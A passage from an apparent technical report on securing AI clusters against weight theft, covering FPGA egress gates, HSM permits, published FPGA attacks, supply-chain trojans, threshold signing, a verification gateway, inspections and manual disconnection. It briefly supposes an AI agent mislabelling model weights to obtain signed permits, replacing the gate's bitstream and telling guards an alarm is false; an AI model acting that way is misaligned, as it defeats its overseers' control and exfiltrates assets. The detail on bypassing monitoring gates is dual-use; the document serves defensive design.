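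The state still has to succeed on its first attempt against the real target, because a failed attempt erases the permit key. It might instead measure the module's power draw or response time, since a mesh doesn't block either measurement. That would work only if the module's code had a flaw like Infineon's, but measuring wouldn't necessarily trigger an alarm.

A Level 4 HSM in a guarded cabinet is therefore a sensible choice for the company, though nobody can show that it would resist a state with unlimited time. An authority that licenses chips abroad can avoid part of the problem by keeping its signing HSMs in its own country, since the chips hold only its public key.

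## FPGA configurations and compromised supply chains

An attacker may be able to defeat the gate in the running example without tampering with the chip. Most FPGAs lose their circuits when the power goes off and reload them from a bitstream at the next start, so an attacker could replace the detector by replacing the bitstream. The new circuit could forward every packet and still send the HSM believable summaries, so the log would look normal even if the packets contained the model's weights. An attacker could achieve the same result by changing the chip before delivery, and the company would find that change harder to detect.

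### How an FPGA loads its bitstream

The bitstream usually sits on a separate flash chip next to the FPGA. An attacker who can reach the board can copy the bitstream by tapping the wires between the chips or by reading the flash chip directly, according to *SoK* (2026), a review of two decades of research on hardware reverse engineering. Most modern FPGAs therefore support encrypted and signed bitstreams. *BOLT* (2025), which describes a secure data accelerator, gives the steps at start-up.

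1. The FPGA reads the encrypted, signed bitstream from the flash chip.
2. It checks the signature with an RSA public key stored in the FPGA.
3. If the signature is valid, it decrypts the bitstream with a secret AES key, which is also in the FPGA.
4. It loads the result into its configuration memory, which sets the LUTs and the wiring between them.

The signature on the gate's bitstream matters more than the encryption, because an attacker who can replace the bitstream controls the gate, while one who can only read it learns which patterns the gate looks for and can try to avoid them.

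These protections are usually optional. The owner has to burn the keys into the FPGA's fuses and enable a setting that makes it refuse unsigned files. Encrypting the bitstream doesn't protect neural-network weights that the FPGA loads separately from external memory, as *Toward Secure AI at the Edge* (2026) points out. For the same reason, the gate's pattern table needs its own signature if it is stored in external memory.

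### Old versions, debug ports and updates

An old bitstream, like an old model file, still has a valid signature. To stop an attacker from rolling the gate back to last year's patterns, the FPGA can keep a minimum version number in fuses, which nobody can reset. If each increase burns one fuse, 32 fuses let the company retire 32 versions. Many boards also hold a spare bitstream that the FPGA loads if the main one is damaged. An attacker could damage the main one deliberately, so the company has to keep the spare up to date.

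Engineers use a debug port, usually JTAG, to load test circuits and read back the configuration. The company should permanently disable this port before the gate goes into service, even though doing so makes faults harder to diagnose.

SCENIC uses partial reconfiguration to replace one circuit while the rest keep running. This feature can let a circuit inside the FPGA rewrite its neighbours, and a hash of the bitstream taken at start-up won't reveal the change. The company could leave the feature out of the gate if it accepts a short interruption for each update.

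Remote updates are safe only if the FPGA itself checks the signature, because an intruder may control the server that delivers the file. In the running example, three of the five officers approve each new bitstream before the HSM signs it. The worst an intruder on the server can then do is withhold the update.

### Cisco's Thrangrycat flaw

In 2019 Red Balloon Security disclosed a flaw in Cisco's Trust Anchor module, the root of trust in many Cisco routers, switches and firewalls. The company's *Thrangrycat* (2019) describes a lasting bypass of the start-up checks that can also block future updates. *Defeating Cisco Trust Anchor*, by Kataria, Housley and colleagues, explains how they achieved the bypass on the ASR 1001-X router, where the module is a Xilinx Spartan-6 FPGA.

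The FPGA loaded its bitstream from a flash chip without authenticating it, and Cisco's update program didn't authenticate new bitstreams either. Running the program required administrator rights on the router, but the researchers had found a second flaw that let a remote attacker with a login gain those rights.

If the router's start-up software fails its check, the FPGA resets the router after about 100 seconds. The researchers disabled the reset without working out how the check operated. For each pin of the FPGA, they generated one test bitstream that set the pin high and another that set it low, then compared the two to find the bits that control it. Spartan-6 chips have 150 to 550 pins but tens of thousands of logic cells, so mapping the pins was much easier than decoding the whole circuit. They then found the reset pin by trial and error. Changing 15 bytes disabled the reset and blocked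 further updates to the flash chip. They also had to correct the bitstream's checksums, but checksums only detect accidental damage, and anyone can recompute them.

Cisco had released or was preparing patches when the researchers published, but the researchers argue that a proper fix requires new hardware. That is a serious drawback for equipment that can stay in service for 10 to 20 years. Cisco publicly disputed that the flaw affects the Trust Anchor itself, according to Tenable's *Thrangrycat*.

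The router kept running unless the FPGA stopped it, so an attacker only had to disable one pin. The gate in the running example is harder to defeat this way because traffic has to pass through the FPGA, and disabling an output would close the link. An attacker would need a bitstream that forwards packets, but a competent engineer could write one from scratch, so the gate still has to authenticate the bitstream it loads.

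### Starbleed and JustSTART

Authentication can also fail inside the FPGA. In a flaw known as Starbleed, Ender, Moradi and Paar (2020), in *The Unpatchable Silicon*, broke the bitstream encryption of Xilinx's 7-Series FPGAs, and the attack also worked on the older Virtex-6. (AMD has since bought Xilinx.)

These FPGAs decrypted the bitstream and carried out its commands before they had finished checking that it was authentic. The FPGA decrypted each block by running it through AES and XORing the result with the previous encrypted block. An attacker could therefore change a command by changing the block before it. Suppose a four-bit command is 1100, which the FPGA computes as 1010 XOR 0110, where 0110 comes from the previous encrypted block. Bitstreams have a standard format, so the attacker knows that the command is 1100. Changing 0110 to 0011 changes the command to 1010 XOR 0011 = 1001.

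The researchers used this to make the FPGA copy 32 bits of the decrypted bitstream into a register that kept its contents through a reset. The authenticity check then failed and the FPGA reset, but they could still read the register. Repeating this revealed the whole bitstream, including the secret used for the authenticity check, so they could also construct altered bitstreams that the FPGA accepted.

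An attacker needs access only to the FPGA's configuration interface, which on some systems can be reached remotely. The flaw is in the silicon, so replacing the chip is the only complete fix, according to CASA, the researchers' cybersecurity centre in Bochum.

Newer AMD chips, the UltraScale and UltraScale+ families, had a different flaw. Ender, Hahn and colleagues (2024), in *JustSTART*, found a way around the chips' RSA signature check by sending them large numbers of malformed bitstreams. They also rediscovered Starbleed with the same method. AMD's *Design Advisory for UltraScale/UltraScale+ FPGA Series* (2024) warns that an attacker can load any bitstream if the owner requires signatures but not encryption. The company should therefore enforce both, even if it publishes the gate's design and doesn't need encryption for secrecy.

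### Attacks from 2025 and 2026

Many current AMD chips combine an FPGA with ordinary processors, whose firmware can load the FPGA's circuits or read them back on request. In 2025 AMD disclosed that this firmware didn't check whether the processor making a request had access to the memory named in it, so an attacker could reach protected memory. AMD's *Versal™ Adaptive SoC* (2025) lists patches for its Versal chips from 27 February 2026. For the Zynq UltraScale+, the corrected firmware contains a check that the owner has to switch on, according to AMD's *Zynq™ UltraScale+™ SoC Overwriting Protected Memory Regions Through PMU Firmware*, so an owner who installs the update without changing the settings may still be exposed. The gate would be safer if the chip's processors ran no outside software.

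Other recent attacks require physical access to the chip. In *Chypnosis*, Mitard, Monfared and colleagues (2025) froze AMD 7-Series FPGAs by rapidly lowering the supply voltage from about 1 volt to 0.64. At that level, transistors stop switching but the flip-flops keep their contents. The FPGA's sensors could detect that the clock had stopped, but the circuit that should have erased the secrets needed a clock signal to act. The voltage had to fall quickly, because the voltage alarm went off when the drop took 400 microseconds but not when it took 80.

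The attacker can then read the frozen flip-flops with a laser microscope. Reading one flip-flop took the researchers about 35 minutes, so reading a 256-bit key one bit at a time would take around six days. They didn't extract a whole key, but they used a second method, based on radio-frequency measurements, to recover one byte of a key from a circuit designed to resist side-channel attacks.

AMD believes its Kintex-7 and Artix-7 chips are affected by the Chypnosis attack. In December 2025 it was still investigating the UltraScale+ and Versal families, according to AMD's *Undervoltage-based Static Side-channel Attacks (“Chypnosis”) on FPGAs*. Microchip's *PSIRT-118* (2025) lists the company's PolarFire SoC as affected too. Both manufacturers recommend a sensor that erases secrets without waiting for a clock signal.

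Dana, Butler and colleagues (2026), in *Chypothermia*, got past that sensor by cooling a Spartan-7 FPGA that held a secret key. At room temperature, the sensor detected the voltage drop and erased the key. At −36 °C, the sensor's circuits were slower, and the key survived. The temperature alarm did not go off because the researchers had set it to −40 °C, a realistic limit for equipment that has to work in the Arctic. They also poured liquid nitrogen on a newer Zynq UltraScale+, and its internal clock stopped at about −100 °C, but they didn't read a key from that chip.

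A gate in a heated data centre could have its alarm set at 5 °C, which would rule out the −36 °C attack as long as the alarm works. However, a saboteur could then trigger the alarm with freeze spray. *Toward Secure AI at the Edge* warns that a false alarm could shut down a heart monitor at a critical moment, but for the gate, a false alarm would only cause an outage. Dana and colleagues propose keeping the sensor warm with 1,500 small oscillators, which use about 4,500 LUTs, less than 1% of a large FPGA.

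In 2026 AMD also disclosed two ways to read decrypted configuration data from 7-Series chips with optical equipment. *Optical Probing of Readback CRC Bus* (2026) describes an attack that observes a built-in check of the configuration. *Optical Side-Channel Probing of the Internal Configuration Access Port* (2026) describes one that works during partial reconfiguration, when a design decrypts the new circuit inside the FPGA. AMD considers both attacks outside the chips' threat model and suggests tamper-responsive enclosures for owners at higher risk.

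Such attacks matter because the gate needs its own secret key to prove to the HSM that its summaries are genuine. An operator who extracted this key could put it in a substitute gate that let everything through. If the operator is a suspect, the gate therefore needs an enclosure as secure as the HSM's. A company that trusts its guards should worry more about the firmware flaws, since an intruder may exploit those remotely.

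### Why the gate needs its own FPGA

The detector may leave much of its FPGA unused, and the company might be tempted to give the spare capacity another task, such as compressing data for the AI cluster. Cloud providers have considered a similar arrangement, in which several customers, or tenants, share one FPGA.

All the circuits on an FPGA draw on the same power supply. When one of them works harder, the voltage falls slightly and its neighbours slow down. A tenant on a shared FPGA can measure this with a ring oscillator, which is a loop of an odd number of inverters whose output flips between 0 and 1. Counting the flips in a fixed period shows how the voltage is changing, so the tenant can monitor another circuit without any connection to its data.

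Suppose the gate encrypts its summaries with a 128-bit AES key, and the other tenant knows the contents of several thousand of them. For the first byte of the key, the tenant tries all 256 values, predicts for each value which summaries should take the most power to encrypt, and keeps the value whose predictions best match the measurements. Doing this for all 16 bytes takes 4,096 guesses instead of up to 2^128. Masking, which mixes the data with random numbers, makes the attack harder but not necessarily impossible.

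A tenant can also inject faults without touching the board. Switching on thousands of oscillators together can lower the voltage enough to make other circuits miscalculate. *FLARE* (2025) describes a fault attack on partial reconfiguration that changes the address where the FPGA puts a new circuit. If the company updated its detector through partial reconfiguration, the new version might end up in the wrong place. Dana and colleagues mention Pentimento, an attack that uses lasting changes in a cloud FPGA's transistors to recover data from an earlier user.

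A cloud provider could reject bitstreams that contain ring oscillators, but researchers have built oscillators that avoid the usual loop. Giving the gate its own FPGA is more reliable and costs little compared with an AI cluster. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) similarly considers using separate hardware to run AI workloads and to verify them, because a flaw in an AI chip that does both can undermine the verification.

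### From design blocks to delivery

Signed bitstreams give no protection if somebody has altered the circuits that check the signature. A hidden, malicious change to a chip's circuits is called a hardware trojan. *ZTEE*, by the blockchain research organisation Flashbots, describes the stages a secure chip goes through from design to user. The table adapts those stages to the gate.

| Stage | What somebody could alter |
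|---|---|
| Purchased design blocks | A licensed part, such as a memory controller, could contain a hidden function that the buyer can't inspect |
| Design software | The program that turns the design into a layout could add a circuit or weaken the random number generator |
| Fabrication | The factory could add transistors or change the chemical treatment of existing ones |
| Key provisioning | Whoever puts the secret key into the chip could keep a copy |
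| Packaging and testing | One of as many as ten parties could swap the chip or leave a test mode open |
| Delivery | A courier or customs officer could replace the board, the flash chip or the whole gate |
| Configuration | The software that builds the bitstream could insert a bypass |

Ordinary tests rarely find a trojan that stays inactive until it is triggered. If the trigger is one particular 64-bit number, trying every possibility at a billion a second would take 585 years. But a circuit that detects such a number needs more than 400 transistors, so an inspector may be able to see it. Infrared imaging can show unexpected areas of transistors without damaging the chip, but it needs a clear view of the back of the chip, which a tamper-detecting mesh would block.

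The most thorough method is to remove the chip's layers one at a time and examine each under an electron microscope. This can reveal even changes to the chemical treatment of individual transistors, but it destroys the chip, so the company can use only chips that haven't been inspected this way. Suppose the company buys 50 FPGAs, picks two at random for the gate and its spare, and has the other 48 taken apart. If a tenth of the manufacturer's stock contained a trojan that the microscope could reveal, the chance of finding at least one would be about 99%. If somebody had altered just one of the 50, there would be a 4% chance that the company had picked it for the gate or the spare.

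The inspectors also need a trusted layout to compare the chips against, because comparing chips with each other wouldn't reveal a trojan present in all of them. Manufacturers and factories usually keep these layouts secret. Signed records of a chip's history, which the industry association SEMI has promoted, make it harder to substitute a counterfeit, but they can't rule out a trojan in the original design.

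In April 2026, Ilhan, Withers and colleagues reviewed the available defences in *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing*, a paper for Oxford's AI governance programme. They considered attacks from design through manufacturing and concluded that no single technique provides enough protection. They recommend combining several, with the strictest checks for the chips whose compromise would do the most damage. They also suggest neutral verification bodies and ways for manufacturers to share evidence without revealing trade secrets.

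This approach suits the gate because a company can afford to destroy 48 FPGAs to protect a whole cluster, but nobody could inspect a million AI chips as thoroughly. A government might therefore get more assurance from closely inspecting a few gates and HSMs than from lightly inspecting every AI chip, provided that all the traffic passes through the gates.

### Whether an FPGA is easier to trust

Petrie and Aarne favour FPGAs for their guarantee processor partly because they should be easier to audit, and there is a good case for this. The manufacturer of a dedicated detector chip knows which wires carry the verdict and can place a trojan there, whereas an FPGA manufacturer doesn't know which of a million LUTs a customer will use for the verdict, and the customer can move the circuit with every new version. An FPGA's logic also consists of repeated blocks, so an inspector can compare each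 one with its neighbours.

If the company publishes the gate's source code, outsiders can build the bitstream themselves and compare its hash with the signed version's. They usually need the manufacturer's closed software to build it, and a bypass inserted by that software would appear in both copies, so the hashes would still match. Auditors could also work backwards from the bitstream to the circuit. *SoK* reports that researchers can often decode one element of an FPGA and apply the result to similar elements across the chip. Attackers can use the same knowledge to alter a bitstream, as they could with Cisco's pins.

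Unlike the regular part of the chip, the circuits that load the bitstream, store the keys and connect to the network are fixed and in known places. A trojan that made the loader accept a second signing key would give whoever held that key control of every design, wherever the customer put the detector.

An FPGA can also be reconfigured after delivery. A factory has to plan a trojan long before it knows how anyone will use the chip, whereas an insider or an AI agent can try to replace the bitstream at any time while the gate is in use. Bitstream replacement is probably the larger risk for the company, whose most likely opponents are intruders, insiders and its own agents. The argument from regularity matters more between rival states, because each may suspect the other's factories.

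The company can reduce the reconfiguration risk with a physical switch that makes the flash chip read-only. Replacing the bitstream would then require a visit to the locked cabinet, but a gate with a short list of patterns should rarely need remote bitstream updates. Officers could still approve urgent changes to the pattern table remotely.

### The Keystone breach

Even a perfect inspection helps only if the company installs the device that the inspectors approved. Devices often prove their identity with a key from the manufacturer. In October 2026, an attacker stole such a key from Keystone, which makes hardware wallets, small devices that hold their owners' cryptocurrency keys.

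To check that a Keystone hardware wallet is genuine, its owner uses it to scan a QR code on Keystone's website. The wallet decrypts a number in the code and displays it, and the owner types that number into the website. A correct answer shows only that the wallet holds the authentication key. An attacker used a flaw in a monitoring tool on the website to copy that key, so counterfeit wallets could now pass the check, according to The Hacker News' *Keystone to Destroy 18,835 Hardware Wallets After Hackers Steal Device Verification Key* (2026).

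The wallets store the key in memory that accepts only one write, so Keystone can't replace it in existing devices. It decided to destroy 18,835 unsold wallets and put a new key in future ones. It told customers that a wallet delivered before 20 October, when it discovered the break-in, is genuine if it passes the check. Passing no longer proves that a wallet with the old key is genuine if it arrived later. The cut-off date isn't entirely reassuring, because Keystone hasn't said when the attacker first got in. It has reported no counterfeits or thefts.

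The attacker also obtained 25,964 customer records, including delivery addresses, which would help someone send a counterfeit to a particular person. An attacker could target an AI company in the same way by intercepting its new gate and delivering a copy that passes the manufacturer's check but lets all traffic through. Replacing devices would also cost far more than it did for Keystone. At $30,000 each, 18,835 AI chips would cost about $565 million.

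A safer design gives every device its own key pair and certificate, as Nvidia does for its GPUs. The website that checks devices then needs only public keys, so an attacker who broke into it would find no private keys to put in counterfeits. Someone with stolen signing credentials could still request certificates for counterfeits, so the manufacturer should compare its signing HSM's records with its production figures. It should investigate if, for example, it made 10,000 devices but signed 10,003 certificates.

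The company can also stop relying on the manufacturer's key once the gate has passed inspection. The gate would generate a second key pair at a key ceremony, and the HSM would then accept summaries only from the holder of the new private key. The HSM would reject summaries from a counterfeit swapped in later, even one with a valid manufacturer's certificate, unless the attacker had also extracted the new key from the original gate.

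## Designs that tolerate a compromised component

Even careful inspection may miss a compromised gate or HSM. The company can limit the damage by designing the system so that no device can open the link, forge a permit or falsify the log on its own.

### Majority voting and shared flaws

Suppose three processors check the same traffic and the system follows the majority. If each fails independently with probability 0.1, exactly two fail with probability 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 = 0.027, and all three fail with probability 0.1³ = 0.001. The majority therefore fails with probability 0.028, compared with 0.1 for a single processor.

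A shared flaw can reduce or eliminate this gain. If half of each processor's 10% risk comes from a bug in code that all three run, the majority has a 5.8% chance of failing, and adding more processors can't bring that below 5%. If the bug accounts for the whole 10%, three processors are no better than one. Attackers also make failures less independent, because someone who breaks into one processor will try the same method on the others.

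Buying from different makers helps less than one might expect, because their products can share a weakness. The Chypnosis attack affects FPGAs from both AMD and Microchip, and TEE.fail worked on processors from both Intel and AMD. Two brands of HSM may also contain the same chip or cryptographic library, so the company should ask its suppliers which ones they use.

The device that counts the votes is another weak point, since an attacker who controls it can override the vote. The company can avoid this by putting two gates from different makers in series on the link, so that a packet gets out only if both let it through. If each gate independently had a 10% chance of wrongly passing a forbidden transfer, there would be a 1% chance that both did. However, outages would be more common, because the link stops if either gate breaks down. If each gate independently had a 10% chance of breaking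 down, the link would have a 19% chance of stopping. That seems a good trade for a company that is more worried about theft than delay.

### Splitting the signing key

With M-of-N approval, several officers have to agree, but one HSM still holds the whole permit key. In threshold signing, several modules each hold a share of the key and produce a signature together without ever assembling the whole key. Such schemes can stay secure even if an attacker controls some of the modules (NIST, 2019), but their implementations are harder to validate.

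Schnorr signatures, which are similar to ECDSA but have simpler arithmetic, show how this works. The private key is again *d* and the public key is *Q* = *dG*. The signer picks a secret nonce *k*, computes *R* = *kG*, and hashes *R*, *Q* and the message to get a number *e*. It then computes

*s* = *k* + *ed* (mod *n*)

and the gate accepts the signature if *sG* = *R* + *eQ*.

Let *n* = 101 and let the key *d* be 17, and suppose three modules hold the shares 22, 27 and 32, which are points on the line 17 + 5*x*. Any two shares determine the key. The first two, for example, give 2 × 22 − 27 = 17. A thief who opens one module gets only one share, which isn't enough to recover the key. To sign, suppose modules 1 and 2 pick the nonces 4 and 9, so that *R* = 13*G*, and *e* is 10. Module 1 computes 4 + 10 × 2 × 22 = 444, which is 40 modulo 101. Module 2 computes 9 − 10 × 27 = −261, which is 42.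 The results add up to 82, the same value a single signer would get from 13 + 10 × 17 = 183.

Real schemes add steps to stop a dishonest module from choosing its nonce after seeing the other's. ECDSA is harder to split because its formula multiplies two secrets, *k*⁻¹ and *d*, so the modules can't just add their results. Efficient methods exist for both, but ML-DSA, the post-quantum algorithm that looked best for permits, is harder still. According to *FIPS 204-Compatible Threshold ML-DSA via Shamir Nonce DKG* (2026), one approach produces signatures of about 17 kilobytes, five times the normal size, which a standard gate would reject.

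*TALUS* (Kao and Chang, 2026) describes a signing scheme whose signatures any ordinary ML-DSA verifier accepts. One version relies on a TEE, which is a concern after the TEE.fail attack, and the other needs an honest majority of modules. The paper also proves that a class of such schemes leaks the private key after about 2^30 signatures. The company would take over 14,000 years to make that many at 200 permits a day, but an authority making 23,000 signatures a second for embedded off switches would take 13 hours.

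Standards for threshold schemes are still some way off. *NIST First Call for Multi-Party Threshold Schemes* (Brandão and Peralta, 2026) asks for schemes whose outputs are interchangeable with those of ordinary schemes, so that a gate could check a signature the same way regardless of how many modules produced it. By mid-October, NIST had collected 60 preliminary proposals but hadn't confirmed a deadline for full submissions.

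The company can already buy two HSMs from different makers, give each its own key, and have the gate require a signature from both. One HSM could sign each permit with P-384 and the other with ML-DSA. Threshold signing is more useful when the verifier has room for only one public key, as in a chip with a key built into its circuits.

Neither method helps if both HSMs receive the same misleading request. If one server supplies both with the job's label and the customer's address, an agent that mislabels the model's weights as "results" will get valid signatures from both. The second HSM should therefore get its list of customers from a different source.

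### A gateway that neither side has to trust

The company chooses all of these devices, so an outside inspector has little reason to trust them. The company can rig its own processor to misreport what left the cluster, but if the inspector supplies the processor instead, the inspector can use it to spy on the company. A chip that both sides trust would solve the problem, but supply-chain attacks make one very hard to find.

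The Secure Gateway Device proposed by Cankaya and colleagues processes packets leaving the cluster. Each side supplies some of the device's processors and checks the output of the other side's, so neither has to trust the other's processors.

1. The packet reaches the gateway before the data centre encrypts it for the outside world.

2. The gateway normalises the traffic. It overwrites the header fields that could hide a message, sets padding to zero, and releases packets on a fixed schedule. It keeps a table of the changes so that replies still reach the right connection.

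3. The inspector's processor hashes the payloads, meaning the contents without the headers, in groups of packets.

4. The hashes go to the inspector over a separate fibre. On the way, they pass through a timing stage that the company controls, so the inspector's processor can't signal secrets by sending hashes early or late.

5. The company stores the original data. Later, the inspector picks some of the hashes, and the company has to send the matching data to a secure facility, which repeats the computation and checks that it produces the same output.

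Passive optical splitters let the company and the inspector check each other. A splitter sends part of the light in a fibre down a second fibre. It has no software to hack, and an optical isolator stops anyone from sending light back. One splitter gives the company a copy of everything that goes to the inspector, so it can recompute the hashes and confirm that nothing else is leaving. Another, placed after the timing stage, lets the inspector confirm that the company hasn't altered the hashes.

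A hash could still reveal secrets if it covered too little text. A packet with a single token has only about 200,000 likely contents, so the inspector could hash each possibility and see which one matches. Hashing about 100 packets together prevents this.

The company could also check its gate's summaries by placing a splitter after the gate to feed a second device from another maker. That device could count the bytes again and raise an alarm if the totals differed.

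#### Random numbers from two distrustful parties

Some header fields have to be unpredictable, because an outsider who can guess a connection's starting sequence number may be able to hijack the connection. But if the company or the inspector chose these numbers, it could hide data in them.

The company and the inspector choose a random number together. Each side picks its own number at random and sends the other a hash of it, which commits it to that number. Both then reveal their numbers, check them against the hashes, and combine them with XOR. If the company picked 1010 and the inspector 0110, the result is 1100. The result is random as long as at least one side chose at random, and neither can change its number after seeing the other's. With numbers this short, either side could find the other's by hashing all 16 possibilities, so each should add a long random string to its number before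 hashing.

The two sides prepare these numbers in bulk and use them in a fixed order, so packets don't have to wait. Both sides can use the splitters to check whether the gateway used the right numbers.

#### What 3,200 challenges can detect

The inspector doesn't need to check every record. If a fraction *p* of the records is false and the inspector challenges *k* of them at random, the chance of finding at least one false record is

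1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

Cankaya and colleagues give an example in which a company misreports 0.1% of its records and an inspector makes 3,200 challenges. The probability that every challenge misses the misreported records is 0.999^3,200, or about 0.041, so the inspector would catch the company with a probability of about 96%. The total number of records hardly matters, so 3,200 challenges work for a small cluster or a huge one.

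A full 100 Gbit/s link carries about 1,080 terabytes a day, so one record in a thousand adds up to roughly one copy of the company's model. If the company sent that copy out over 100 days instead of one, only 0.001% of the records would be false, and 3,200 challenges over the whole period would have about a 3% chance of catching it. The inspector would need 3,200 challenges every day to get back to a 96% chance.

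The formula also assumes that the inspector recognises every false record it challenges, which depends on the facility that repeats the computations. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues also propose combining special-purpose verification hardware with a data centre that both sides have verified. They think such a scheme could be ready within a few years if governments made a serious effort.

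Cankaya and colleagues estimate that, for a cluster of 100,000 GPUs, the company would have to keep at most 1,260 petabytes of data a year. They estimate that the hard drives to store it would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1% of the cost of the data centre.

The gateway remains an untested design. A Python simulation handled about 39 Mbit/s, though other researchers have built devices that clean up packet headers at 100 Gbit/s. The design assumes that the gateway is the only path out of the cluster, and it does not include a way to search for hidden radios and cables. Even if everything worked, a determined operator could leak some information inside traffic that looks legitimate.

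The gateway produces evidence but doesn't block anything, so a thief would be caught only after the data had left. That may be enough to deter a government that wants to stay in a treaty, but the company would still need its gate.

### How many devices a cheat must alter

Nuclear inspectors rely on evidence in a similar way. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which Ansari uses as a model for AI hardware, keeps accounts of nuclear material, sends inspectors, and uses cameras, environmental samples and satellite images. It can't remotely shut down a reactor. A state needs several kilograms of plutonium for a bomb, so the inspectors mainly have to notice if that much goes missing.

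AI chips are similar in that one altered chip is of little use. Suppose a country has declared 100,000 chips and needs 10,000 of them for a forbidden training run. To use them, it has to break the seal on each one. If inspectors examine 50 chips at random, the chance that they miss every broken seal is 0.9^50, or about 0.5%. Even if they noticed a skilfully repaired seal only half the time, they would still have about a 92% chance of catching the country. If the country needed only 1,000 chips, inspectors who noticed every broken seal would have to examine about 300 chips for a 95% chance of catching it.

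Ansari argues that physical attacks on individual chips don't scale, because editing or probing thousands of them would be too expensive even for a state. Seals on a large number of chips therefore don't have to be unbreakable. For verification, Petrie and Aarne ask only that nobody can tamper with a large number of devices unnoticed.

This reasoning fails in three situations. First, a cluster may have a single gate, and an attacker who alters it controls all the traffic, so random sampling is useless. The gate and the HSM need enclosures that resist and respond to intrusion, and both need to be inspected every time. Second, Ansari considers supply-chain compromise the more serious threat from states, and an altered factory design could affect every chip without breaking a seal. Third, after TEE.fail, one opened server can yield a key that can be used to attest for a thousand others, so counting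 seals works well only if each device can attest for itself alone.

If inspectors come once a year, a country that breaks its seals the day after they leave has almost a year to use the chips.

### Recovering from a compromise

Once the company knows or suspects that a component has failed, it has several ways to regain control, each of which works against only some attackers.

| Measure | Attacker it stops | Attacker it doesn't stop |
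|---|---|---|
| Revocation | A thief with a key that the owner knows is stolen | A thief whom nobody has noticed |
| Key rotation | A thief who copied the old key and then lost access | An intruder who is still inside and can misuse the new key |
| Allow-list of processors | An outsider with an attestation key from an unlisted machine | An insider who can open a listed machine |
| Location check | A smuggler who moves chips abroad | An operator who misuses chips at the approved site |
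| New algorithm | Somebody who can break the old algorithm | Somebody who steals the new key |
| Manual disconnection | An intruder or AI agent that controls every server | An operator who refuses to disconnect |

#### Revocation and rotation

Revoking a key works only if the devices that check signatures receive the notice. An intruder could block that notice, just as they could block a stop command, so the gate should stop accepting a key unless it regularly receives a fresh, signed list of revoked keys. The company should sign that list with a different key from the one it might have to revoke.

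Expiry dates are a fallback, but they can be set too far ahead. Intel has proposed signed statements of who owns a particular machine. *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026) explains that these statements have no built-in way to announce a revocation, and that Intel's software gives them a default lifetime of five years. If a cloud provider sold a server after one year, the statement could keep naming the provider as owner for another four. The paper recommends shorter periods.

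Key rotation also works against thefts that nobody has noticed. After a known theft, the company should find out how the thief got in before replacing the key, or the thief may steal the new one too.

#### Allow-lists after TEE.fail

Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues (2025) point out in *Proof of Cloud* that an ordinary attestation report shows what code is running but not where. A customer therefore can't tell whether a server is in a guarded data centre or on an attacker's workbench, where an attack like TEE.fail is possible.

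To narrow this gap, *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) proposes an allow-list of known processors. The organisation that runs a machine signs a certificate for the processor's unique identifier. The verifier checks the attestation report as usual, then compares the identifier in it with the one in the certificate. An attacker who extracted a key from their own processor would fail this test, because the manufacturer's certificate ties the key to that processor. The check adds about 5 milliseconds. The organisation can also revoke its certificate without waiting for Intel or AMD.

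A similar service already exists. Google's *TDX CVM attestation and provenance* describes a public registry where a customer can look up a processor and see its region and when Google last renewed its attestation certificates. Flashbots has built this check into its own software but stresses that customers still have to trust the hosting provider. Rezabek and colleagues think a large provider that attacked its customers would lose far more in reputation than it could gain. That is reasonable for ordinary customers, but less so if a government can give the provider secret orders.

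In the running example, the HSM could release the model's decryption key only to processors on the company's list. This would stop an outsider with a stolen attestation key, but it would do little to reassure a regulator who suspects the company. *Attestable Audit* (2026) recommends that a neutral third party host the machine in such cases, because a self-hosting developer could forge certificates.

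A thief may have extracted a second-hand processor's key before the company bought it. In the Intel forum post *How to recover trust in Intel TDX platform*, Elod asked how to deal with this, since the theft could happen months or years before the processor goes into service. Sakurai suggests using a function such as Intel's SGX Factory Reset when the machine is first installed. Buying new processors and keeping them under guard from delivery would also help.

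#### Checking where a chip is

A regulator may want to know a chip's location without trusting its owner's list. In a delay-based check, a server at a known place sends the chip a nonce, and the chip signs it and sends it back. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within 4 milliseconds means the chip is at most 600 km away. An operator can delay a reply to make a chip seem farther away but can't make it seem closer.

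With several servers, the chip must lie where all their circles overlap. But the servers' registered locations can be wrong. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) reports a test in which one of 169 measuring points returned a physically impossible time because its registered location was false. The verifier should therefore discard a result that conflicts with all the others.

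These checks are fairly cheap. Ansari cites an estimate that they would need several dozen servers and cost less than $1 million over several years. The United States is also close to requiring them by law. The Chip Security Act, which would require location checks on exported AI chips, passed a House committee unanimously in March 2026, according to *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026). In November it was one of three chip-security bills that the Senate might add to its annual defence bill. An industry association had called the requirement "potentially infeasible", but Nvidia privately told one of the bill's sponsors that it could comply, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026).

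Delay-based location checks address chip smuggling. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites one estimate that over 450,000 advanced AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025. But these checks locate a chip's key rather than the chip itself, so anyone who extracted the key could answer from a small computer near the server while the chip ran somewhere else. The checks also don't reveal who is using a chip over the internet.

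#### Replacing an algorithm

The company has to prepare for a new signature algorithm before it needs one. The command to switch algorithms must itself be signed, so if the old algorithm is already broken, an attacker can forge the command and switch the gate to their own key. The gate should therefore hold a second public key for a different kind of algorithm from the start, and accept a switch only if the command has a valid signature under that key.

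A TEE whose cryptography is built into the chip can't switch at all, as Ansari notes, so its owner has to replace the chip.

#### Pulling the plug

All the measures so far depend on some key or processor that still works. Unplugging a cable requires neither, so the company should have a manual way to cut the network and another to cut the power.

The power switch stops the chips only if it sits between them and the backup batteries and generators. Copies of the model on disks survive both kinds of cut, as does any copy already transferred elsewhere.

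If a guard takes five minutes to reach the cabinet, 3.75 terabytes can leave over the link, almost four copies of the model. A button at a staffed desk could cut the response time to perhaps ten seconds and the loss to 125 gigabytes. The button should have its own wire to a relay on the link, because an intruder could block a command sent through the company's servers.

The company should let any one guard disconnect the cluster but require three of the five officers to reconnect it. Reconnecting by mistake could give an intruder a second chance, which is worse than losing some hours of work to a mistaken disconnection. An AI agent that can message staff might tell them that an alarm is false, so guards need written permission to disconnect without asking anyone first. They should also practise using the disconnect switch, which may not work if nobody has tried it in three years.
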